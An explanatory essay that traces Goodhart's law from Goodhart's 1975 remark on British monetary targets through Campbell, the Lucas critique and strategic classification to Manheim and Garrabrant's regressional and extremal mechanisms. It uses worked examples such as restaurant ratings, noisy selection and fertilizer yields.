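# Goodhart's law from monetary policy to AI: analogy with human behaviour or statistical result?

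## What Goodhart, Campbell and their successors said

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people treat it as a target. A school whose funding depends on exam results will tend to teach to the exam, and the results then become a worse measure of what its pupils know. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and it began as a remark about the money supply. Social scientists later applied it to schools, hospitals and universities. More recently, AI researchers have applied it to their own field, because training an AI system usually means adjusting it to raise a score that only approximates what the developers want.

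Teachers and bankers can know that somebody is watching a number, and their money or jobs can depend on it. It is not obvious that a training algorithm is in a comparable position. Anyone who applies Goodhart's law to AI therefore needs to explain why it should hold there, and what counts as an explanation depends on what the law was originally about.

### Goodhart's remark of 1975

A central bank cannot set inflation directly. In the early 1970s many began to aim instead for a chosen growth rate, or monetary target, for some stock of money, hoping that inflation would follow. In *Setting monetary objectives*, the Bank of England called the money supply an "intermediate target", meaning a quantity that the authorities steer for the sake of something else. Money can be defined in more than one way, and the British authorities watched both a narrow measure, M1, which is roughly cash and current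 accounts, and a broad one, £M3, which also includes deposits that pay interest.

The scheme relied on a stable demand for money, the relation between how much money people and firms hold, their incomes and the going interest rate. If that relation is stable, money growth is informative about growth in incomes and prices, and interest rates can keep money growth in check. The Bank assigned Goodhart to test whether it was. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the results, published in 1970, looked quite stable for both M1 and £M3. The Bank used them as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, since a predictable response to interest rates would make those limits unnecessary. The new system came in during 1971. Broad money surged in 1972 and 1973, and the relation for £M3 broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart's estimate.

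"Control purposes" refers to that change of use. Goodhart had estimated the relation from years in which the authorities ran policy by other means, and the Bank then ran policy on the assumption that the relation would continue to hold. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes Goodhart's explanation that past relationships "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities" and were not guaranteed to hold once the aim changed. As an example from outside banking, Steele notes that purchases of wedding rings predict weddings a couple of months later, and perhaps births a year or so after that. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

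Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists two papers by him in the conference volumes, which it published in 1976, and identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* as the one that first mentions the law. He had noticed that money-demand relations had broken down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected the aggregate that the country's central bank had preferred. So he added what he later called a "jocular footnote", in which he named a law after himself. Later writers quote the law as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...", wording that McIntyre (2000) traces to page 96 of Goodhart's 1984 book *Monetary Theory and Practice*.

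Goodhart has never claimed much for his law. In his 1997 memoir he found it "slightly odd" to owe his public reputation to a minor footnote, and in an interview that appears in Radix UK's *Big data* he called it "a throwaway line in a speech". He admits this most fully in *Goodhart's law*, an unsigned blog post written in the first person as Goodhart. It appears to be a copy of his entry of the same name in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (second edition, 2025). There he compares his law with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that past relations cannot predict the effects of a new policy because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. He says that Lucas had an analysis, while he himself had "just some limited empirical observation". He was right to be modest, because the countries he was looking at had all just been through the same oil shock and burst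 of inflation, which he concedes would have weakened the relations to some extent anyway.

### Campbell's version

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had been writing along similar lines. He argued that the more people use "any quantitative social indicator" to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, by alexwlchan, quotes this sentence alongside Goodhart's. Campbell had educational tests in mind, among other things, and EPFL's page on the law describes how people have used it to argue against high-stakes testing in American schools.

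Writers usually cite Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which Sketchplanations, a site of explanatory drawings, dates to December 1976. That would put him after Goodhart, but Jeff Rodamar argued in *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has the better claim to priority because versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in the AI safety paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accept that Campbell "arguably" came first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says so without the qualification and adds that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently.

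Campbell's claim is broader than Goodhart's, and that matters more than who was first. Both said that a relation stops holding, but Campbell added that the activity being measured gets worse. A central bank that loses its money-demand relation has lost an instrument, whereas a school that gives up history to drill for a mathematics test has damaged the education the test is meant to check.

### How the law came to cover every measure

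The name was already familiar enough in economics for Evans (1985) to put it in the title of a journal article on American experience, *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*. The version most people now quote came from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, opened with Goodhart's law as the rule "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the spread of auditing in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) reworded Hoskin's phrase as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

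McIntyre, who kept a page on the law's history at Cambridge, credits Strathern with restating it "more succinctly and more generally". Strathern's version is more general because it covers any measure, while Goodhart had written about a statistical relation between quantities, estimated from data. Goodhart also hedged with "tend to", whereas Hoskin wrote "every" and Strathern allowed no exceptions, though Goodhart left out the hedge when recalling the line in 1997. "Target" is narrower than "control purposes" in one respect, since it suggests a person being judged by a number. In 1975 "control purposes" covered any policy that relied on the relation, and in 1997 Goodhart was still describing the aggregates that failed as each bank's preferred "indicator".

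None of this widening came with a new test of the claim, but Strathern did have a specific case in mind, which was examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*. Once everybody expects to get an upper second, the second-highest class of British degree, the grade is less useful for distinguishing between students. That failure is much more specific than "ceases to be a good measure", and readers can't tell from the famous sentence alone that she meant it. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning is now ambiguous.

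### Goal, measure and pressure

To define the terms, suppose a visitor to a large city wants a good dinner and chooses a restaurant by its average online rating.

What she wants, good food, is the *goal*, G. She cannot observe it before she eats. The rating is the *measure*, M, which many writers call a proxy. Put both on the same ten-point scale and the gap between them is the *discrepancy*, so that

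M = G + discrepancy.

A place that deserves a 7 but is rated 9 has a discrepancy of 2, perhaps because its only three reviewers all came on a good night.

So far the visitor is only engaged in *selection*, picking among existing restaurants without changing any of them. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly her choice favours high values of the measure. It is weak if she will accept anything in the top half of the list and strong if she insists on the first out of ten thousand. *Intervention* acts on the causes of the rating or of the food, and it can change the relation between the two. An owner who hires a better cook raises both, while one who gives a free dessert for every perfect review raises only the rating. The dessert is also a *strategic response*, since the owner knows how diners use the list and gains from a high place on it. Steele's ban on wedding rings is an intervention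 without any strategic response to a measure, because rings never caused births and couples carry on as they would have without the ban.

### Four ways to stop being a good measure

The mildest failure is *shrinkage*. Restaurants reach the top of the list partly because they are good and partly because their ratings happen to be too high, so on average their food is worse than the rating suggests. It may still be well above the city's average, in which case a visitor who uses the list expects too much but is still better off than one who picks a restaurant at random.

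*Loss of correlation* concerns the ranking inside the group she has selected. Among places rated above 9.5, the differences in rating are tiny compared with the discrepancy, so the ratings no longer separate better restaurants from worse ones. Strathern's degree grades fail in this way. The group as a whole can still be far better than the restaurants left out of it, and a stricter cut-off can keep bringing slightly better food even as the correlation inside the group falls towards zero.

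With a *plateau*, more pressure still raises the rating but no longer improves the food. With a *reversal*, it makes the food worse. A reversal can happen without anyone cheating. Restaurants with a perfect 10 mostly have only a handful of reviews, because at least one of two thousand reviewers will have been dissatisfied. A visitor who insists on a 10 may well eat worse than one who accepts a 9.

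The figures below are invented. They give average food quality under shrinkage alone, a plateau and a reversal. Loss of correlation has no column because it concerns the order within a group, which averages do not show.

| Restaurants selected | Average rating | Food: shrinkage only | Food: plateau | Food: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Top tenth | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
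| Top hundredth | 9 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Top thousandth | 9.5 | 7.75 | 7 | 5.5 |

The first two rows are identical in all three cases, so someone who has applied only mild pressure and found that the measure works cannot tell from that experience which column describes the situation.

Manheim and Garrabrant, who sort the law into four mechanisms, are concerned with the worse end of this range. They define their subject as the use of a metric to the point where further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", meaning a plateau or a reversal. Goodhart observed in 1975 that a relation had stopped holding, but he did not show that monetary policy would have gone better if the Bank had steered less aggressively. The slogan makes it easy to forget that an argument for shrinkage or a loss of correlation does not, by itself, establish a reversal.

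### Analogy or derivation

There are two ways to extend Goodhart's law from central banks and schools to AI. One is by analogy. Targets went wrong when people pursued them, an AI system in training resembles a person pursuing a target, and so the same should happen to the AI system. The strength of this argument depends on whether people and AI systems are alike in whatever caused the trouble. If the trouble came from bankers and teachers who understood the measure and stood to gain from it, then the argument requires AI systems to have something like understanding and something like gain. Analogies for the law are easy to make. McIntyre calls it "a sociological analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle", because measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison has some merit, but nobody could use quantum mechanics to predict which monetary aggregate would fail.

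The other way is a *derivation*, which starts from a general result. If a measure is the goal plus a discrepancy, and the discrepancy has certain properties, then enough pressure on the measure has a certain effect on the goal. One then checks whether the central bank and the AI system each meet the conditions. This doesn't depend on whether a machine resembles a person. A derivation can also give a negative answer, because the result gives no reason to expect trouble where the conditions fail.

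The sources closest to the law support both readings. The article in which Radix UK published Goodhart's interview describes the law as "really a statement about how people behave". Manheim holds that some forms of the problem are "unavoidable due to the nature of metrics", whether or not people are involved. Goodhart has since addressed the question in a 2023 article on the law and machine learning, written with Christopher Hennessy and included in LSE's list of his publications.

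Even the observation behind the 1975 footnote is open to both readings. According to *Goodhart's law*, each country tended to choose the aggregate whose relation with incomes had looked most stable until then. Anything chosen for its outstanding record is likely to do less well afterwards, because part of the record was luck. This effect, called shrinkage, comes from selection alone and would have occurred even if no banker had changed his behaviour. It could explain why the chosen aggregates disappointed, but it is a poor explanation of why they would do worse than the ones the central banks had passed over. In Britain, the relation for M1 held up while the one for the chosen aggregate, £M3, collapsed. Nor had the Bank chosen £M3 mainly for its stability; Goodhart recalled that it did so largely because it could break £M3 down by the sources of credit behind it. Something affected £M3 in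 particular, and the candidates are the change of policy itself and the way banks and their customers responded to it.

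## The view that the law is about people who respond to a target

If banks and their customers broke the relation for £M3 by changing their behaviour, then Goodhart's law looks like a claim about people. A money-demand relation sums up what many people chose to do in certain circumstances. Once the authorities start to rely on the relation, those circumstances change, people choose differently, and the relation no longer describes their choices.

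On this view, Goodhart's law needs a responder, meaning somebody who learns how a number will be used, has a stake in it and can do something about it. Where there is no responder, citing the law is an analogy. A steam boiler, for example, has no responder. An engineer can work out its pressure from its temperature and control one through the other, and that relation has held through a couple of centuries of such use. This position on AI is a reconstruction from economics, and none of the economists below states it in that form, but they did work out in detail how people's responses make a measure unreliable.

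### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, an American macroeconomist, published the best-known version of the argument in 1976. He was criticising the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote such a model roughly as

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance).

Here θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist would put each into F and keep θ fixed.

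Lucas objected that θ changes when policy changes. It summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect to happen, and their expectations depend on how the government behaves. An economist who holds θ fixed assumes, usually without noticing, that people will go on expecting the old policy after the new one has begun.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms saw every change in the credit as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants a temporary credit, because firms will hurry to buy while it lasts. Using a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit could have about seven times the estimated effect when it is switched on. A credit that lasts a year on average, with gaps averaging five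 years, would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He expected more realistic assumptions about delays to reduce these numbers somewhat, but an error of that size would still make the estimate useless for planning.

He made the same argument about the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, output rises when prices go up by more than sellers expected, because each seller mistakes part of the general increase for stronger demand for her own goods. If inflation is usually 2%, a year of 5% inflation raises output, and an economist looking at the data would see a reliable trade-off. But if the government holds inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect 5%, and the extra output disappears.

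Nobody in these examples cheats or is paid according to a measure. Lucas's argument requires only that people look ahead, so it covers more than gaming. He also allowed that θ can drift for other reasons, such as new technology. The failure of a relation after a policy change is therefore not enough alone to show that people responded to the policy.

### Authorities and employees

In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, since people who face a target usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet it. He adds that the law is "rather more general", because the authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may change their own behaviour to hit the number, or ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the number.

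This adds to Lucas's argument, in which the government wants to know what its policy will do but gets it wrong. Goodhart's authorities may prefer not to find out. A ministry that has promised shorter hospital queues benefits as much as the hospitals do from a definition of waiting that makes queues look shorter, so nobody with access to the figures has a reason to correct them.

A measure can also do harm when it is accurate and everybody is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even where good, objective measures of output exist and staff would respond strongly to a bonus. They start from the fact that most jobs consist of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure, and that time and attention spent on one task are not available for another. An employee on a fixed wage has no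 financial reason to favour the measured tasks. Once the employer pays for results on those tasks, only time spent on them earns her extra money, so she spends less time on the others.

Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week, half on exam preparation and half on things that no exam covers. A bonus for exam results might get her to work 45 hours, with 35 spent on exam preparation. Her pupils' results improve, and they do know more of what the exam tests. But the other teaching has fallen from 20 hours to 10. If that teaching matters enough, the pupils are worse off, and it would be best to offer no bonus, however good the exam is.

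The multitask model therefore gives a reason to expect a reversal, which Goodhart's remark about money did not. It also neatly explains Campbell's claim that indicators damage the activity they are supposed to monitor. The gap between the measure and the goal is everything valuable that the exam leaves out, and the bonus widens it because the teacher's effort is limited.

### Goodhart's own model of machine learning

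In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to data instead of a person writing the rule by hand. Lenders use it to decide who gets credit, and insurers use it to forecast payouts. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) asked what happens when the people whose data go into such a rule know what it is.

In their model a statistician has clean data on a past group, whose members had no reason to manipulate anything. She fits a rule to these data, publishes it and applies it to a new group. Each member of the new group wants a high prediction and can alter the inputs at a cost. With a single input x, which a person shifts by an amount a, the rule is

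prediction = intercept + slope × (x + a).

Let the cost of the shift be (c/2)a², which is small for small shifts and rises faster as a grows. A person gains slope × a from the shift, so they increase a until the gain from a little more equals its cost, at a = slope/c. The prediction then rises by slope²/c, at a total cost to the person of slope²/(2c).

If the slope is 2 and c is 4 (figures chosen here for illustration), everyone shifts the input by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, and every prediction rises by 1. Hennessy and Goodhart call this rise "Goodhart bias".

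This does surprisingly little harm to the lender. Every prediction has risen by the same amount, so the rule ranks applicants exactly as it would have with clean data. The predicted values are too high, but the statistician can correct them by lowering the intercept by 1. The applicants lose, because each still spends 0.5 and gets nothing for it. An applicant who stopped spending would do worse, because the lower intercept would make their predicted value too low.

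The correction depends on the cost of manipulation. For financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart think it may be more realistic for the cost to depend on the percentage by which a firm exaggerates. With the same slope and c, each firm would then inflate its figure by half, so a firm with a true value of 10 would report 15 and one with 20 would report 30. The error now grows with the true value, so the statistician has to correct it by reducing the slope from 2 to about 1.46 rather than by lowering the intercept. At that slope, firms exaggerate by about 37% and the predictions are correct. The firms also keep their ranking in this case.

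Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general method. For each rule she might publish, the statistician works out how the people in the old data would have changed their inputs if they had faced it, then picks the rule that predicts best after those changes. Lucas had allowed for this kind of correction, since he thought economists could forecast how people would respond to a policy that everyone understood.

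They also found that a standard machine learning technique, penalising large slopes, happens to discourage manipulation. Statisticians often use it to stop a rule from fitting noise in the data. With several inputs and equal costs, the bias is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c, so a single slope of 2 produces twice as much bias as two slopes of 1. But the statistician does not bear the applicants' costs, so she will choose a weaker penalty than somebody who took those costs into account.

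In this article, a party that uses machine learning measures people and firms. So when Goodhart wrote about AI methods, the responders were still human. That fits the view that the law is about people who respond to a target, although he and Hennessy do not claim that the law has no other application.

### Why differences between people matter

The repair works because the statistician knows the cost of manipulation and, in the main model, everybody faces the same cost. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, dropped the second assumption. In their model, some people are better at gaming than others, and nobody can see who they are. Frankel and Kartik point out that most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis concerns manipulation that destroys no information once the statistician adjusts for it.

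Consider a search engine that ranks websites by their text. Each site has a true relevance, η, and its owner has a gaming ability, γ, which covers skill at search engine optimization and willingness to do it. The search engine sees only

x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight that the ranking gives to x, and m says how easy x is to manipulate. If all owners had the same γ, the last term would be the same for every site and x would reveal η perfectly. When γ varies, a high x may mean a relevant site or a busy owner. The greater the weight on x, the more of its variation comes from gaming.

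Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m = 1, and relevance and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive designer, who uses data from before anybody had a reason to game, gives x a weight of 1. If she keeps re-estimating the weight as the owners adapt, it settles at 0.68, where the rule is the best response to the data it produces. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59. The last two columns of the table follow from their formulas. The designer would get an error of 1 if she ignored the data and treated every site as average.

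| Rule | Weight on the data | Variation in relevance that the data explain | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Best rule | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Repeated re-estimation | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

In this example the naive rule does no better than ignoring the data, even after the designer corrects it for the average amount of gaming. The data are perfectly informative only when she does not use them, but giving them a moderate weight still removes about 70% of the error.

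The best rule is hard to stick to. Once owners have adapted to a weight of 0.59, they game less and the data are more informative, so the designer would do better in the short run by raising the weight to about 0.74, but the owners would then notice and game more. A dominant search engine might be able to keep to the lower weight, but a bank that ignored useful credit information would lose business to its competitors. This result assumes that the designer doesn't value gaming ability itself. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that it can reverse if she values that ability highly enough, as a college might value the skill of preparing for a test.

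Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, reached a similar result for borrowers who can either inflate their figures by a fixed amount or leave them alone. If all of them inflate, a lower intercept fully restores the lender's predictive power. If only some do, the lender predicts less well because it cannot tell which ones inflated. Gamba and Hennessy conclude that a lender may sometimes do best to put *more* weight on the figure, so that every borrower finds it worth inflating.

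This makes the people-centred view more precise than the slogan about measures and targets. If everybody games a measure equally, their scores shift but their ranking stays the same, so gaming alone doesn't show that the measure has stopped working. Whether it still works depends on how much people differ in their ability or willingness to game it, compared with how much they differ in the quality it is supposed to capture.

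### Classifiers and predictions that change their subjects

Computer scientists encountered the same problem because their software was making decisions about people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to select pupils, until parents found out and bought books that nobody reads. The paper cites Goodhart's law as the classical statement of this problem.

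They describe it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees the rule and can change the input at a cost, which is worth doing only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth. Jury wants to classify people by their original inputs. For many kinds of cost, Jury can come close to the best possible result by allowing for these changes when it chooses the rule. Suppose the school wants families that own at least 50 books, and a place is worth more to any family than the price of 100 books but less than the price of 101. The school can then demand 150. Families with 50 will buy the other 100, but families with fewer would have to buy at least 101, which would cost more than the place is worth to them.

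The trick relies on costs having a simple structure. Hardt and colleagues showed that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, finding a rule that no small change would improve is also intractable. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But they modelled the spammers' costs themselves, so the test doesn't show how actual spammers would have behaved.

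People can respond to a prediction without trying to game it. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. Strategic classification is the special case in which D changes because people game the rule.

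The simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin lands heads more often than not, by a margin of μ + εθ, where μ is the natural margin, θ is the margin that the model predicts, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A model trained on data from before any forecasts learns a margin of 0.2, and using it raises the true margin to 0.24. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 0.24, which raises the true margin to 0.248. With further retraining, both the prediction and the true margin settle at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point "performatively stable". A model that predicts a margin of one third has a smaller average error, even though its prediction is too high, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

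Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way when the data respond weakly enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise it may never settle. Like Hardt and colleagues, they tested their theory on real data with a simulated response.

Performative prediction challenges the view that the law is about people. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data shift, whereas the other approaches start from what people want. D(θ) does not require anyone to want anything. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, describes work on AI models that learn from material they generated themselves, where retraining stabilises as long as the share of generated material is small enough. Hardt (2026),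 in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a new explanation of why training language models on their own output can remain stable. In these cases the data respond to the model because the model wrote some of them, whether or not any person noticed. A defender of the view can require only that something responds, but then people are no longer essential to the view.

### Training without a responder

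Each of these models includes a case in which people don't respond to the target. If manipulation is infinitely costly in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, nobody shifts an input and the bias is zero. If m is zero in Frankel and Kartik's, the naive weight of 1 is correct. Gamba and Hennessy state that when borrowers cannot manipulate, the coefficients from clean data remain the best. Perdomo and colleagues note that when ε is zero, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples.

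In a common way of training an AI system, developers collect human judgements of the system's answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then adjust the system so that the reward model gives it higher scores. During this adjustment, the judgements have already been collected and the reward model doesn't change. No person in the process learns about a target or changes what they do because of it. According to the people-centred view, this case is therefore closer to the boiler example than to the bank example. If the finished system scores well but behaves badly, then on this view the developers should look for a mistake in the reward model or the data, and "Goodhart's law" is at best a vivid name for what went wrong.

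On this view, the law still applies to many uses of AI. People respond to credit scoring, spam filters, search rankings and the benchmarks developers use to compare their systems. A trained system might itself count as a responder, but that would have to be shown from how such systems behave. Proponents of the view deny only that we can learn from the record of banks and schools what to expect when an algorithm raises a fixed score.

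The economics is, however, a weak argument that a responder is *necessary*. Without a response, these models could hardly have found a problem, because they assume that the relation in the old data also holds for new cases, however extreme. They also judge a rule by its average error over everybody, which is a poor guide to its error in the few cases with the highest scores, the ones that matter to someone choosing the best. The restaurant visitor who insisted on a perfect 10 could easily eat worse than one who accepted a 9, even if no restaurant responded to her. Anyone who thinks the law requires a responder has to say that her bad dinner was not an example of it.

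## The view that the law follows from statistics

People who think that Goodhart's law follows from statistics build on cases like that of the restaurant visitor who insisted on a perfect 10, where nobody changed their behaviour in response to her. They hold that choosing by an imperfect measure affects what gets chosen in predictable ways, and that these effects can be derived without mentioning anybody's motives.

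In AI research, this argument often starts from a scheme that Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2017 and extended with David Manheim in 2018. It splits the law into four mechanisms. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing by the measure also selects for noise in the measure. In *extremal* Goodhart, the highest values of the measure lie outside the range where it tracked the goal. In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure, or on something connected with it, breaks its link to the goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the only one of the four that needs a second agent, an agent with a different goal exploits the measure.

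The first two don't require anyone to act on the world. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a set of possible states, each with a goal value G and a measured value M. A "regulator", who cannot see G, keeps every state whose M is at least some threshold c. In this model, applying more optimization pressure only means raising c.

### Selecting for noise

The regressional model is M = G + noise, where the noise has a normal distribution. To see what it implies, suppose that the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option has a measured value of 4. Its goal value and its discrepancy add up to 4, and because both come from the same distribution, there is no reason to expect either to be the larger. The expected goal value is therefore 2, half the measured value. For other independent normal variables with means of zero, the rule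 is

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(discrepancy)),

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose that only the top 1% of options by the measure are kept. The measure is the sum of the two variables, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the options kept have an average measured value of 3.77 and an average goal value of 1.88. Selecting the top 1% by the goal itself would give an average goal value of 2.67. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

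| Options kept | Average measure | Average goal | Average goal if chosen by the goal itself | Correlation of measure and goal among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

The correlation falls because selection reduces the spread of the measured values. In the top 1%, their standard deviation is only 0.44, while the part of the goal that the measure cannot predict has a standard deviation of 0.71, the same as in the whole population. The best prediction of the goal value is still half of M at every level, and the measure is no worse than before at predicting it for any single option.

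This model produces shrinkage and a loss of correlation, but never a plateau or a reversal. The average goal value rises from each row to the next, so a person who faces only this kind of noise should apply as much pressure as she can and expect half of what the measure indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. It is also mild enough that whether it counts as Goodhart's law is disputed, though a heavy-tailed discrepancy can do more damage than a normal one.

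*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this model to an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. The gain on the measure grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), so increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only about 40%. The genuine share of that gain stays fixed at the squared correlation, which is one half in the example above. *Photons = Tokens* concludes that stronger optimization "does not help" and that only better measures do. That is true of the share, but the amount of genuine gain still grows with N because it is a fixed fraction of a growing total.

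### Older names for the same effect

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. It is why pupils who come top in one exam do worse on average in the next, even if they work just as hard.

*Why the tails come apart* (2015) uses the same fact to explain why the people with the most of some useful trait are so rarely the most successful. In its model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though greater intelligence never reduces wealth in this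 model. But a person picked at random from the 10 is still likely to be richer than one picked at random from the 500, and the essay accepts that the top-scoring option remains the best bet.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

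The disappointment remains when the options differ in value and the decision maker usually chooses well. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, one of a set of figures that a faulty simulation had made too low and that Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced in a correction.

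These numbers assume normal errors, but the curse does not depend on that assumption. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, or the decision maker would not have chosen it, and its true value is at most as high. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

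Smith and Winkler expect the disappointment to be smaller when the options share errors. In their example, two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then take an option that looks better than it is. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. Equal gaming left the ranking of loan applicants intact for a similar reason. In both cases, the result depends on how much the discrepancy differs from one option to the next.

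Under Smith and Winkler's result, choosing the top option can still be a good decision, even though the estimate of how well it will turn out is too optimistic. The result is sometimes mistaken for an argument against choosing that option. A statistician who independently reached a similar result and published it in 2007 warns against this mistake in a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).

### Leaving the range where the measure worked

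Only extremal Goodhart explains a reversal when no one responds to the measure. In one of the two forms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, the model behind the measure is too simple, which does little harm within the observed range but a lot outside it.

Suppose a buyer wants farmland with a high yield but can see only how much fertilizer each farm uses. The true relation, which she does not know, is

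yield = 20 + 10x − x²,

where x is the number of bags per acre. Each bag helps less than the one before, and beyond five bags more fertilizer does harm. She has figures from a single valley, with one farm at each level from 0 to 4 bags. A straight line fitted to these five farms gives

predicted yield = 22 + 6x.

In the valley, the line's predictions are never off by more than 2 and have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual yields. She has little reason to look for a curve, so she uses the line to choose from a national list of farms, some of which use up to 10 bags.

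| Bags per acre | Predicted yield (measure) | Actual yield (goal) | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 34 | 36 | −2 |
| 4 | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| 5 | 52 | 45 | 7 |
| 6 | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| 8 | 70 | 36 | 34 |
| 10 | 82 | 20 | 62 |

The farm at the top of her list yields no more than one that uses no fertilizer. She would have done much better with the top farm in the valley. The longer her list is, the more likely it is to include a farm that uses 10 bags. The example involves no luck, so noise cannot explain this result. The farmers also did not know about the buyer.

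In Manheim and Garrabrant's other form, a change of regime, a correct description of the observed range fails beyond some boundary. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which changes the relation between its readings and storm damage. Garrabrant's example in MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the four mechanisms, is height in basketball. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

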